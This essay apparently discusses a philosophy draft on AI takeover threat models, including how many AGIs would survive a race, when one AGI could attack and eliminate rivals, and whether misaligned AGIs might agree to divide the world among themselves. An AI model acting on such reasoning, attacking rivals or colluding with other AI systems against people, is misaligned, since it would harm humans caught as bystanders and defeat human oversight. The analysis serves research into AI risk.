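*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that AI systems probably would check one another. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and people may do reasonably well as members of a coalition, much as small states do. The main danger is a long war among the AIs in which people die as bystanders.

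This argument works only if whether one AGI is aligned is at least partly independent of whether the others are. If each of 20 AGIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If their training is so similar that they are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single AGI. The aligned ones also need enough power for the others to take them seriously. A single aligned AGI among 20 might be able to bargain on people's behalf, but it might also be the first to lose.

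Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then ask whether many AGIs would survive at all. In their simplest model, the first AGI prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defence. The first one ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the model's result, because it is assumed to be the same for both AGIs. Bostrom compared takeoff with lag, but the two approaches differ less than they seem to. An AGI that has improved very quickly could probably also prepare an attack quickly, which would appear in the model as a shorter attack time.

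The lags of 2026 give a rough sense of scale. If a defence took 30 days, a second AGI that was 16 days behind, as GPT-5.5 Pro was behind Mythos Preview, would survive only if the attack took more than 46 days to prepare. If it was 153 days behind, like Kimi K2.6, the attack would have to take more than 183 days. A smaller lag therefore helps the second AGI, but even with no lag it wouldn't survive if attacking were faster than defending.

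Defence may well be slower at first. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 10% chance of repairing the one the attacker found. A defender that finds and repairs all ten is safe from every such attack, so heavy investment can give the defender the advantage.

The outlook improves when the AGIs can choose whether to attack. Defence is favoured because an AGI that isn't sure it is ahead risks being attacked while it prepares its own strike, and because an AGI with many rivals would have to defeat all of them. Leading labs may unintentionally create some of this uncertainty by hiding their best models. But the deterrent works only if the rivals are separate opponents. If 20 AGIs had already agreed on how to divide the world, they would have no reason to fear each other.
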